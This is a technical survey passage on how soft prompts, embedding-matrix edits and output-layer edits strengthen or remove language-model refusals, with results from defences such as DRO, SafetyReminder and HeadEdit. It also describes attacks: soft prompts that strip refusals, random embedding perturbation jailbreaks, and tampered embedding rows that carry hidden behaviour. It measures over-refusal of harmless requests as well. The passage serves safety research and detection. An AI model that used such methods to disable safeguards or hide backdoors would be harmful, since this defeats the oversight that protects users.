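Even without a safety prompt, a straight line could largely separate the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, toward the region where the models refused more often, but did not noticeably improve the separation. This suggests that the models could already distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones and the safety prompt mainly made them more likely to refuse.

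Adding a safety prompt is like raising the constant γ in the previous section's toy output layer, which increases the refusal score for every text. The models' behavior is consistent with this. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 answered 20% of harmful questions, down from 65%. With the same prompt, Llama 2 Chat refused 21% of harmless questions, up from 4%.

A better prompt would move harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. Zheng and colleagues tried to train one with a method called Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). They initialized a soft prompt with the embeddings of a written safety prompt. They also fitted a linear classifier that uses the final hidden state, reduced to four dimensions, to predict how likely the model is to refuse, then estimated the refusal direction as the direction in which the classifier's score rises.

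Training compares the classifier's score under the new prompt with its score under the original one. If Δ is the increase, the loss for one question is

−l·log σ(Δ) − (1 − l)·log(1 − σ(Δ)),

where l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, an increase of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 on a harmful question and 2.13 on a harmless one. Training therefore pushes the two groups apart along the refusal direction. Another term penalizes movement in all the other directions of the hidden state, to protect the model's general abilities. A third term trains the prompt to keep harmful and harmless questions distinguishable.

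Trained on only the 200 questions, DRO outperformed both the written prompt and plain prompt tuning, which trains the vectors to reproduce example replies. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that the eight models answered.

| Test | No safety prompt | Written prompt | Plain prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| AdvBench | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
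| AdvBench with text added to defeat refusals | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |

DRO also reduced refusals of harmless questions to 2.0%, from 7.1% with the written prompt. A prompt that made refusal more likely for every request could not have improved both figures. The same prompt vectors can affect requests differently because each block combines them with the request's vectors.

DRO left general quality about the same. On harmless instructions, a judge preferred the models' replies to those of an older OpenAI model 63.5% of the time with DRO and 62.5% with the written prompt. Plain prompt tuning lowered the rate to 56.3%, and DRO without the penalty on other directions lowered it to 52.6%.

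Plain prompt tuning also made some models less safe. With the written safety prompt, Llama 2 Chat answered none of the AdvBench requests that had adversarial text added, but after plain prompt tuning it answered 27% of them. The vectors were trained on example replies to 200 plainly worded questions, only half of them harmful, and the training evidently did not generalize to requests of a different form. An average over several models can hide such failures, since plain prompt tuning improved the average on all three tests.

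The trained vectors stayed very close to their starting values. When Zheng and colleagues matched each vector to the nearest real token, they recovered the original written prompt in 18 of 24 cases and a slightly different version in the other six. Someone who inspected the DRO vectors this way would probably see an ordinary safety prompt and miss the change in behavior.

### Reviving a refusal partway through a reply

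A safety prompt at the start of a conversation may lose its influence once a model has begun a harmful answer. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. An attacker can hide a harmful request in an image or alter the image to make the model more likely to comply. Tang and colleagues noticed that a manipulated model often wrote a harmful answer and then ended with a warning that the activity was illegal or dangerous. Words about safety were common near the beginning and end of replies and rare in between.

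Harmful and harmless requests were also easy to distinguish from the model's hidden states when it began its reply, but much harder to distinguish partway through. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model could still recognize harm but that something temporarily suppressed this ability. They therefore trained a soft prompt to insert into the reply.

The prompt has only four vectors. Training used 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples, each with a partial reply. The prompt should make the model stop and refuse if the reply has begun harmfully, and otherwise continue as usual.

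When the model is in use, the software appends the four vectors after every 16 tokens and checks the resulting hidden state with a linear classifier trained to detect harmful requests. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the vectors stay in the text and steer the model toward a refusal. Otherwise the software removes them and the reply continues. Because the vectors come after the request and everything written so far, they can attend to all of it, which a soft prompt at the front of the input cannot do.

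Tang and colleagues tested two models on three sets of harmful requests and three kinds of adversarial attack. The table gives the average attack success rate and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images. The activation-steering defense is ASTRA.

| Defense | LLaVA-1.5-7B attack success | Qwen2-VL-7B attack success | LLaVA-1.5-7B ability | Qwen2-VL-7B ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
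| None | 76.1% | 50.0% | 27.9 | 52.3 |
| Written reminder | 60.8% | 29.7% | 27.6 | 55.9 |
| DRO | 62.0% | 43.0% | 29.0 | 54.1 |
| Activation steering | 13.3% | 7.8% | 27.8 | 56.2 |
| SafetyReminder | 5.0% | 4.7% | 28.0 | 52.6 |

SafetyReminder had the lowest average for both models, although activation steering did better against one attack that alters the image. Refusals of harmless questions rose only from 2.3% to 3.7% for LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% for Qwen2-VL. DRO was much weaker here than in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, particularly against altered images. SafetyReminder also includes a classifier and repeated checks during the reply, so comparing it with DRO doesn't test soft prompts alone.

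The tests do not appear to include attacks designed to evade both the classifier and the inserted vectors, so the gains may be smaller against an attacker who knows about the defense. The defense also requires an operator to keep running extra software, which anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out.

Tang and colleagues also trained versions of the prompt with only part of the training objective. With no defense, the average attack success rate across four of the tests on LLaVA was 78.4%. Training the prompt's vectors only to make the classifier detect harm lowered the rate only to 74.7%. Training them only to produce the right text lowered it to 19.7%, and combining the two objectives lowered it to 6.2%. Tang and colleagues suspect that training on the classifier objective alone raised the classifier's score without making the model refuse.

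This matches a result from Zheng and colleagues. When they removed the refusal term from DRO and kept the term for distinguishing harmful questions, the models answered 10.0% of AdvBench requests, almost the same as with the untrained written prompt. In both studies, making harm easier to detect in the hidden state did not by itself make the model refuse. Recognizing harm and declining to help therefore seem at least partly separate.

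### One vector against over-refusal

In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced the soft prompt to a single vector, which has 4,096 numbers in some of their models. Their method, Single Token Alignment, keeps the model frozen and aims to stop it from refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, while preserving its refusals of harmful ones.

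Because the method trains so few parameters, the choice of examples matters a great deal. Strict filtering removes examples that would give a confusing signal, and focal weighting then gives difficult examples more weight. In its usual form, focal weighting multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − q)^g, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct result and g is often set to 2. With g at 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if q is 0.9 and 0.25 if q is 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on borderline requests, where over-refusal is most likely.

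Yu, Chen and colleagues tested nine models, including vision-language and reasoning models, on ten datasets and report that their method balances safety and helpfulness better than competing methods. Zheng and colleagues' findings make this result plausible. If the blocks already represent most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the vector only has to change how strongly that difference affects refusal. It would probably be less effective where the model can't tell the two apart.

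### Soft prompts that remove refusals

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) found that soft prompts were about as effective as fine-tuning at removing refusals from the models of that time, with success rates of 93.6% for soft prompts and 88.8% for fine-tuning. Soft prompts also recovered much supposedly unlearned knowledge. The gap of about five points is too small to show that soft prompts are more powerful, because the main measure of success was the absence of refusal phrases. The results are stronger evidence that a few trained vectors at the input could undo most of the refusals in a model whose developers had trained it extensively to refuse.

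More recently, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, found that even untrained disturbance of the input embeddings eventually produced at least one unsafe answer to each of 100 benchmark prompts on six open-weight models. This is a weaker claim than a steady change in behavior. If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability q on each independent try, the chance of at least one in k tries is

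1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q is 5%, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 64% after 20 tries and 99.97% after 160. So a model that refuses 19 times out of 20 would almost certainly fail this kind of test eventually, even though it would usually refuse a single request.

How much the disturbance can add also depends on how often a model answers unsafely without it. With no disturbance and 20 tries per prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one unsafe answer to 8% of the prompts and Mistral 7B to 99%, so the disturbance could add almost nothing on Mistral. One of the other models needed up to 160 tries with the disturbance on a few prompts, compared with the 20 tries given to undisturbed models.

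These points don't explain the whole effect. Most prompts needed far fewer tries, and the rise from 8% to 100% on Llama 3.1 8B is too large to come from a few extra attempts. False alarms are also less of a concern than in many studies, because the researchers read every reply that their AI judge had marked as unsafe. However, many other replies were nonsense, endless repetition or text unrelated to the request, and these became more common as the disturbance grew. A successful soft prompt changes what a model usually does, whereas random disturbance makes the model erratic. Some of the erratic replies are unsafe, so random disturbance can still help someone who can retry easily and recognize a usable answer.

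### What a soft prompt cannot supply

In their unlearning experiments, Schwinn and colleagues tested soft prompts on a version of Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Without a soft prompt, this model answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. With the best soft prompt, it gave at least one correct answer to 30.9% of the questions. The text used to train the prompt did not contain the answers, and a prompt trained on some of the questions still reached 28.6% on others, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

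These figures exaggerate the soft prompt's own contribution, because the original model's score comes from one answer per question. Drawing 100 varied answers to each question from the forgetful model, with no soft prompt, recovered 27.8%. On a set of 55 questions, the difference between 27.8% and 30.9% is about two questions. Repeated sampling alone could apparently recover most of the missing knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence that the unlearning was weak than that soft prompts are powerful.

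There is less evidence that a soft prompt can teach a model something new. When Belanec and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on grade-school math problems, prompt tuning lowered its accuracy from 79.2% to 73.6%. All six other methods lowered it further, so the problem may lie in the training data or settings. Still, the result fits the view that a soft prompt is better at selecting a skill the model already has than at teaching it a new one. A soft prompt can carry some information, as the theory in the previous section shows, but it is poorly suited to storing a large body of technical knowledge.

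Soft prompts can also overfit. In the Harry Potter experiment, larger soft prompts recovered less knowledge than small ones, even though they had more numbers to adjust. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewarded an agreeable opening rather than a correct answer. A larger prompt can fit that opening more closely while making the rest of the reply worse. Tang and colleagues saw a related trade-off, where a longer safety prompt disrupted the replies and reduced the model's general ability.

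Compliance is therefore a poor measure of how much useful help a model gives. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether answers to the harmful requests were correct, or whether the soft prompts made the model fabricate more. They found that the replies were fluent, but fluent replies can be wrong. The original model got about two thirds of the Harry Potter questions wrong, although there was no reason for it to refuse them. If a model were equally inaccurate on a dangerous subject, a soft prompt that removed every refusal could bring the attack success rate close to 100% while most of the answers remained useless.

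## Tuning the embedding matrix alone

Unlike a soft prompt, an edit to the embedding matrix becomes part of the model file, so everyone who downloads the file gets it. If a text contains no affected token, the edited model computes exactly what it did before. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper on teaching models new words, describes this as a guarantee that the output stays identical when the new word is absent.

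An edit can add a row for a new token, change a row already in use, or retrain the whole matrix. There is good evidence about new rows and new vocabularies, but very little about how retraining the whole matrix affects refusal.

### A new row for a new token

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. Each new word's embedding row started as a copy of an unrelated word's row, and training changed only the new row. The training examples came from 700 ordinary questions, each followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word named. For one word, the example answers were all refusals with made-up excuses.

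A judge model rated how strongly each reply refused, from 1 to 10. The model's normal replies averaged 1.3 and the example refusals averaged 9.1. On 100 new questions, using the word closed 95% of that gap, for an average score of about 8.7. Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what the word meant and turned its descriptions into a plain English instruction, which closed 76% of the gap.

One new row can therefore make a chat model refuse ordinary questions. This is weaker evidence about whether a new row can remove refusals, because none of the words stood for answering harmful requests and the model could already decline requests.

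Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a new word steered a model better than LoRA did with the same data and training settings. LoRA might do better with its own settings, since identical settings can favor one method, as they may have in the benchmark where prompt tuning performed badly. The effect of a new embedding row also depends on the surrounding sentence. In *Concept Tokens* (2026), a row trained on definitions of hallucination made a model hallucinate more when the prompt asked for the concept and less when the prompt negated it.

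A new token can also protect a model during fine-tuning. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model misbehave much more widely. Inoculation prompting counters this by putting an instruction to misbehave before each harmful example, so that the model associates the behavior with the instruction. But any user can later type that instruction, which can bring the misbehavior back. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the instruction with a new token trained to represent the behavior, then deleted the token's rows before deployment. In one test, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on reckless sports advice using each method, then typed the English instruction. The model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after a recent version of ordinary inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new method.

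Deleting the row only hid the behavior, which returned when Africa and Holmes put the row back. The method also failed on two other tasks, which involved harassment and agreeing with users' wrong answers. The method fine-tunes the blocks with LoRA after training the token, so these results don't measure what a new row can do by itself.

### A new vocabulary on frozen blocks

Most experiments on larger changes to the matrix have the harmless purpose of adapting a model to another language. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, began with a version of BERT that had seen only English. They froze its blocks and trained a new embedding matrix on text in a second language. They then restored the English matrix, froze it, and tuned the blocks on a task in English. Finally, they swapped in the second language's matrix and tested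 the model on the same task in that language, in which it had seen no examples of the task.

One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy averaged 67.8% over 15 languages, compared with 71.1% for models that had learned both languages together from the start. Guessing would score about 33%. The gap was wider on a harder test, finding answers in a paragraph, where the scores were 61.1 and 67.0. A version with small trained adapters inside the blocks reached 66.8. *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* (2021) similarly reports that training only the input and output layers worked reasonably well but training everything worked better.

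Recent work usually keeps the old vocabulary and adds tokens to it, which takes few parameters in a large model. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that 1,000 new tokens add fewer than 5 million parameters. In *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) added over 80,000 tokens to Gemma 3 12B, a base model, so that it could process Ukrainian with fewer tokens. They froze the transformer blocks and the old embedding rows, and trained the new rows so that an attention layer about a third of the way through the model gave nearly the same output for each piece of text as it had with the old tokens.

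| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Comprehension and knowledge (accuracy) | Translation and summaries (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vocabulary | 78.2 | 12.7 |
| New rows estimated from similar tokens, no training | 43.0 | 2.1 |
| New rows trained to predict text | 73.8 | 8.7 |
| New rows trained to match attention | 77.3 | 11.8 |

The blocks kept nearly all of the model's measured ability, but only when the new rows suited them. When the estimated rows in the table were left untrained, the model lost almost half of its accuracy and most of its ability to write. With another way of estimating the rows, it kept more of its accuracy, at 54.0%, but scored almost zero on translation and summaries. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) suggests why good rows can work. Language models merge the pieces of a word into a single internal vector and can also take such a vector as input, so a new row can supply the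 vector that the blocks would otherwise assemble.

Some scores fell, which the averages don't show. On long documents, the score for translation into Ukrainian fell from 14.4 to 8.7, although the score on a second test in the same direction rose from 3.5 to 4.7. Smaller models lost more. Qwen 3 4B's comprehension and knowledge score, averaged over four other languages, fell from 61.1 to 54.0.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl note that their method cannot give a model skills it lacks. That limit follows from the training objective, which only trains the model to copy the original, so it doesn't show that tuning embeddings can never teach a model anything new. *Cross-Attention is All You Need* (2021) provides more direct evidence. Tuning only the embeddings failed at translation, which the paper attributes to a lack of translation knowledge in the frozen layers.

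The blocks can even work without learned embeddings. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained models of about 1.7 billion parameters from scratch and gave each of 49,152 tokens a fixed 16-bit code instead of a learned embedding. The best of these models scored 53.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 57.8% for a model with an ordinary embedding matrix. Blocks can evidently construct most of a word's meaning, though in an ordinary model the embedding matrix may supply more of it.

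These results give some reason to expect a model's refusals to persist after its vocabulary changes. In the BERT experiment, the blocks learned a task with one embedding matrix and performed it with another, and refusals learned in English could carry over in the same way. But in the experiments on existing models, researchers chose the new rows to keep the model working as before. Rows could also be trained to change the model's behavior, and these experiments don't test how large that change could be.

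### Checking a downloaded matrix

Yang, Backes and colleagues showed in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) that a changed token's embedding row in a redistributed model can carry hidden behavior, including loss of refusal, while normal use looks unaffected. Redistributed copies are popular partly because many are quantized, which means they store each number with fewer bits and need less memory. Yang and colleagues reported that in March 2024 the original Llama 2 had about 1.4 million downloads and one user's quantized copy had about 248,000.

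Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a change. If the affected token occurs once in every 10 million tokens of normal text, a test with 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each has about a 2% chance of including it. Inspecting the matrix is more reliable because it has a limited number of rows. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 rows, which take up about a gigabyte at 16 bits per number.

The simplest check is a file hash, a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file. If the hash matches the one for the official release, the files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch is very little evidence of anything, since quantizing, fine-tuning or saving the model in another format also changes the hash. The check therefore can't verify the modified copies that many people want.

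A recipient can also subtract the official embedding matrix from the downloaded one, row by row. Every difference should be zero if the copy is unmodified, if its publisher fine-tuned only the blocks, or if it was quantized with the embedding matrix kept at its original precision. The subtraction therefore reveals any changed row, even if the tokenizer is identical to the official one.

Other copies are harder to check. If quantization rounds each number to the nearest 0.001, rounding alone can change a number by as much as 0.0005, and a small enough edit could be hidden among these changes. If the publisher has disclosed the quantization software and settings, quantizing the official model the same way gives a better comparison. Full fine-tuning can legitimately change thousands of rows, and added tokens have no row in the official model to compare with.

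Without an official copy, a recipient can look for rows of unusual length (norm). Hewitt and colleagues noticed that their trained rows sometimes became unusually long. When they added a penalty to keep the length near 1, the words generally worked slightly better, so a normal length doesn't prove that a row is harmless. Tokens that were rare in training can also have odd rows in a model nobody has tampered with, so an unusual length doesn't prove tampering.

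A suspicious row still needs testing, by comparing the model's replies to prompts with and without that row's token. Finding no suspicious rows in the embedding matrix doesn't rule out changes to the blocks or the output layer.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the whole embedding matrix of an aligned chat model, freezes everything else, and measures refusal. The embedding test by Hossain and colleagues isn't such an experiment, because it uses temporary vectors instead of a stored matrix.

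Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) did the closest work, in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They added tokens for seven languages to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the input and output layers along with the first two and last two blocks. Their safety tests measured truthfulness and whether the models assigned higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones, so they don't show how often the models would refuse a harmful request.

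Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. After training, Yamaguchi and colleagues restored the original input and output rows for these tokens. Without this step, the Llama model's average score fell from 47% to 39% on an instruction-following test and from 58% to 37% on grade-school math, although the math scores varied widely between languages. A few rows can apparently greatly affect chat behavior when their tokens appear in every conversation.

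Soft prompts have removed most refusals from some chat models, which shows that input vectors can override safety training in frozen blocks. This is indirect evidence about tuning the embedding matrix. New rows can have the same effect if their tokens are in every prompt, because the blocks then receive the same vectors. The result doesn't carry over directly to existing rows, because a word's row has to represent that word in every text, while a soft prompt's vectors have no other purpose.

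If "poison" had the same row in the embedding matrix as "soup", a model that refuses to explain how to make poison would stop refusing, but it would explain how to make soup. A program that looks for refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack. To get a useful answer, the row would have to keep the information that the transformer blocks need to answer the question and lose whatever leads them to refuse, and the two may overlap heavily.

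A token's embedding row is also the same in every context, so an edit that makes "kill" seem less alarming would apply both to a question about a computer process and to a threat, and only the transformer blocks could then tell the two apart. Retraining the whole matrix gives far more freedom than changing one word, since even common words such as "how" can have new vectors, but changing those vectors also affects nearly everything else the model does. Soft-prompt results can't show how much refusal would change before the model's general ability suffered, or whether the change would extend to requests unlike those used in training.

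Tied embeddings are a further obstacle, because changing a token's input row by Δe also changes its output score at every step, from ⟨h, e⟩ to ⟨h, e + Δe⟩. In the kettle example from the first section, the final hidden state was (2, 1), the output row for "stove" was (1, 0.5), and "stove" was about 33 times as probable as "moon". If the matrices were tied and an input edit added 0.5 to the first number in that row, "stove" would become about 90 times as probable as "moon", even though "stove" had not yet appeared in the text. Any change in refusal could then come from the edited input rows or from the changed output scores.

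New tokens can avoid this problem. Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma 3, which has tied embeddings, but they did not let the model generate its new words, so the new rows affected only the input. The Ukrainian experiment also used Gemma 3, but its new rows affected both input and output. A model with separate matrices, such as Llama 3.1 8B, would allow a cleaner test. The test would need to measure general ability alongside responses to harmful and harmless requests, to show whether the model has stopped refusing or no longer understands the question.

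## Tuning the output layer alone

Editing the unembedding matrix doesn't change the hidden states for a given text, only how the model turns them into words. That is enough for some tasks. In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) separated GPT-2's output layer from its input embeddings, which normally share weights, and tuned only the output layer. They tested this "head tuning" on 11 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, usually with 16 training examples. They found it surprisingly effective, and it often did better than ordinary prompt tuning.

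Training only the output layer worked poorly on the random blocks that Zhong and Andreas studied. But GPT-2's pretrained blocks probably already represent whether a review is favorable, so the output layer only has to map that representation to the answer.

### Installing refusals in a base model

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of an aligned model's behavior the output layer can reproduce by itself. They took the base and chat versions of Llama 2, froze the base model, and added a trainable correction ΔU to its unembedding matrix U. Both models then read the same text. At each position, the corrected model computes its next-token probabilities from (U + ΔU)h, where h is the base model's own hidden state. Training adjusts ΔU to bring these probabilities closer to the aligned model's by reducing the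 Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ P_aligned(token) × log[P_aligned(token) / P_corrected(token)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. For example, suppose the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%. If the corrected model has these the wrong way round, the divergence is 1.76. If it gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. Chen and colleagues copied the aligned model's probabilities instead of training on new example answers, so that the correction would not add knowledge that the aligned model lacked.

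The questions came from four datasets. One tests grade-school math, one tests truthfulness, one tests for toxic text, and the fourth, AdvBench, consists of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues used 421 AdvBench requests for training and validation and 100 others for testing. A GPT model graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate counts only replies graded 5.

| Model | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | Math accuracy | Truthful and informative answers |
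|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base with corrected output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Aligned | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| Base with corrected output layer | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| Aligned | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

On AdvBench, the corrected models matched the aligned ones. On math, the correction recovered 53% of the aligned model's gain at 7 billion parameters and 62% at 13 billion.

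A change to the output layer can improve math by prompting the model to lay out the steps, which gives the frozen blocks better text to continue from, but the blocks still have to do the arithmetic. One of the test problems asks for the total cost of several dozen pastries at three different prices. The base model just added up the three prices. The corrected model began with "To find the total cost" and worked out the cost of each kind of pastry. It got all three products right but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

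Chen and colleagues also measured the divergence at each position in 100 test samples. The base and aligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of the reply. The correction brought the divergence there close to zero but was less successful at later positions.

Other model families showed similar results for safety but weaker ones for math. The correction reduced the harmful rate of Mistral 7B from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned version. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate fell from 29% to zero, matching the aligned version. But the correction recovered only about 25% of the math gain in Mistral and 38% in Qwen, so the 58% figure is specific to Llama 2.

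### What a harmful rate of zero can show

AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In the toy output layer described earlier, raising the refusal token's constant far enough would produce that score without using any information about harm. The toxicity test has the same flaw, because a refusal isn't toxic. Chen and colleagues did not test borderline harmless requests, which would have shown whether the corrected model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

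The math and truthfulness results are some evidence against blanket refusal, since a model that refused every question could not have improved on either test. However, the description doesn't specify whether Chen and colleagues used a single correction for all four datasets. If they trained a separate one for each, the AdvBench correction was trained only on harmful requests, so it did not have to learn when to answer. Even a shared correction would only have had to distinguish requests for dangerous help from very different questions, such as math problems.

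Prompting can also make these base models refuse plainly worded requests, without changing any parameters. URIAL, a written prompt with a few example replies, lowered the harmful rate to 7% in the smaller Llama 2 model and 5% in the larger one. In Mistral, the rate with URIAL was 10%, which is two fewer harmful replies than with the corrected output layer. However, fine-tuning Llama 2 on 1,000 general examples of good answers left the harmful rate above 80% in both sizes.

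With 100 test prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Chen and colleagues also tested no adversarial prompts, which is a larger gap. A corrected output layer might fail on such prompts, as plain prompt tuning did on Llama 2 Chat in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the opening words matter

The output layer selects one token at a time, yet the corrected base models gave replies that were safe throughout. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then put similar openings at the start of the base models' replies and had the models continue.

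| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, a reply that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request, and the base models evidently learned this pattern in pretraining. An edited output layer therefore only has to produce the opening of a refusal, and the frozen blocks will usually continue it.

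Safety training seems to rely on the same shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' token probabilities across harmful answers and found that they differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making a harmful opening very unlikely makes the whole answer unlikely, even if the model would still continue that opening as before. Standard training does little to change the continuation, partly because people who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes the harmful openings that would be penalized.

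Little stops the model from complying once a reply has got past its opening. Qi and colleagues trace several known ways of defeating refusals to this weakness, and they found that harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most. A refusal that comes only from the output layer probably has the same weakness, especially since Chen and colleagues' correction worked best at the start of a reply.

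To remedy this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The fine-tuned model resisted three kinds of attack much better, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

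This training changed the whole network. An output layer could learn to stop a harmful answer partway through only if the hidden state at that point still showed that the answer was harmful. In the models Tang and colleagues studied, that signal faded partway through replies, which suggests that deeper safety training usually requires changing the blocks.

A second remedy protects the opening of a response during later fine-tuning by penalizing changes to the probabilities of its first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarizing chats, raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well. The method works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it, so it suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service.

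### Restoring lost refusals

If fine-tuning mostly damages a model's opening words, a small correction at the output might repair them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, which raised its harmful rate from zero to 96%. They expected the fine-tuned model's hidden states to differ from the base model's, so instead of reusing ΔU, they trained another correction that takes a model's logits as input. It keeps the k highest logits, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies the result by a matrix T to get the change in each token's score.

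Chen and colleagues trained T to reproduce the difference between the original base and aligned models, then attached it to the damaged model. The harmful rate fell from 96% to 8%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.6% to 45.6%. They describe this as recovering 88% of the alignment effect, but the drop is 88 percentage points, or about 92% of the original rise. URIAL, which had worked well on the base model, left the harmful rate at 93%. In a milder case, where fine-tuning on ordinary instructions had raised the harmful rate to 20%, the correction lowered it to 5%.

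The method also worked across model sizes. A correction trained on Llama 2 7B reduced the 13-billion-parameter base model's harmful rate from 80% to zero. The two models have different hidden states but share a vocabulary, so each position in the list of logits stands for the same token in both.

The experiment tests a small add-on after the output layer, which is not quite the same as tuning the unembedding alone. The two would be equivalent if T used all the logits, because the logits are Uh and the corrected scores would be Uh + TUh = (U + TU)h. But T uses only the top k logits, and these belong to different tokens in different texts, so the equivalence fails. The experiment still shows that the model's refusals can return without any repair to the blocks.

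Chen and colleagues again measured safety only on harmful requests, so the restored model might also refuse too many harmless ones. The MMLU result doesn't rule this out, because multiple-choice tests often just compare the scores a model gives to the possible answers. A model tested this way could do well and still decline the same questions in conversation.

### Calibrating refusals

A model that already refuses some requests may need an adjustment to which ones it refuses. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted models at the output end without gradient-based training, partly to reduce over-refusal while keeping refusals of unsafe requests.

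The method needs pairs of replies to the same request. For over-refusal, He and colleagues collected harmless requests that the model had refused and paired each refusal with a direct answer. The answer came from the benchmark or from the same model after an instruction that the request was harmless. They then found the directions in which the two kinds of reply differ:

1. Run the model over each request and reply, and summarize the final hidden states of the reply as one vector.
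2. Subtract the direct answer's vector from the refusal's vector.
3. Subtract the average difference over all pairs, to reduce the influence of features they share, such as tone or format.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the remaining differences vary most.

The top few directions, at most eight, become the columns of a matrix V. The edited unembedding matrix is

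W′ = W(I − αVVᵀ),

where W is the original unembedding matrix, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the edit. The product VVᵀh is the part of the hidden state h that lies along the chosen directions. A strength between 0 and 1 weakens that part, 1 removes it, and a higher value reverses it.

For example, suppose V has the single column (1, 0) and α is 0.5, so the edit halves the first number in the hidden state. Let the row for "Sorry" be (1, 0) and the row for "Here" be (0, 2). If a request gives the hidden state (3, 1), "Sorry" scores 3 and "Here" scores 2. The edit changes the hidden state to (1.5, 1), which lowers the score for "Sorry" to 1.5 and leaves "Here" at 2, so "Here" now scores higher. If another request gives (6, 1), "Sorry" still scores higher after the edit, by 3 to 2, so the same edit can reverse a weak refusal without reversing a strong one.

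We get the same scores by editing the matrix instead. The row for "Sorry" becomes (0.5, 0), the row for "Here" stays the same, and the original hidden state (3, 1) again gives 1.5 and 2. In general, W(I − αVVᵀ)h is the same whether we apply the bracketed factor to W or to h. Only the unembedding matrix uses the final hidden state, so the two edits have identical effects. HeadEdit is therefore both an edit to the output layer and activation steering at the last possible point.

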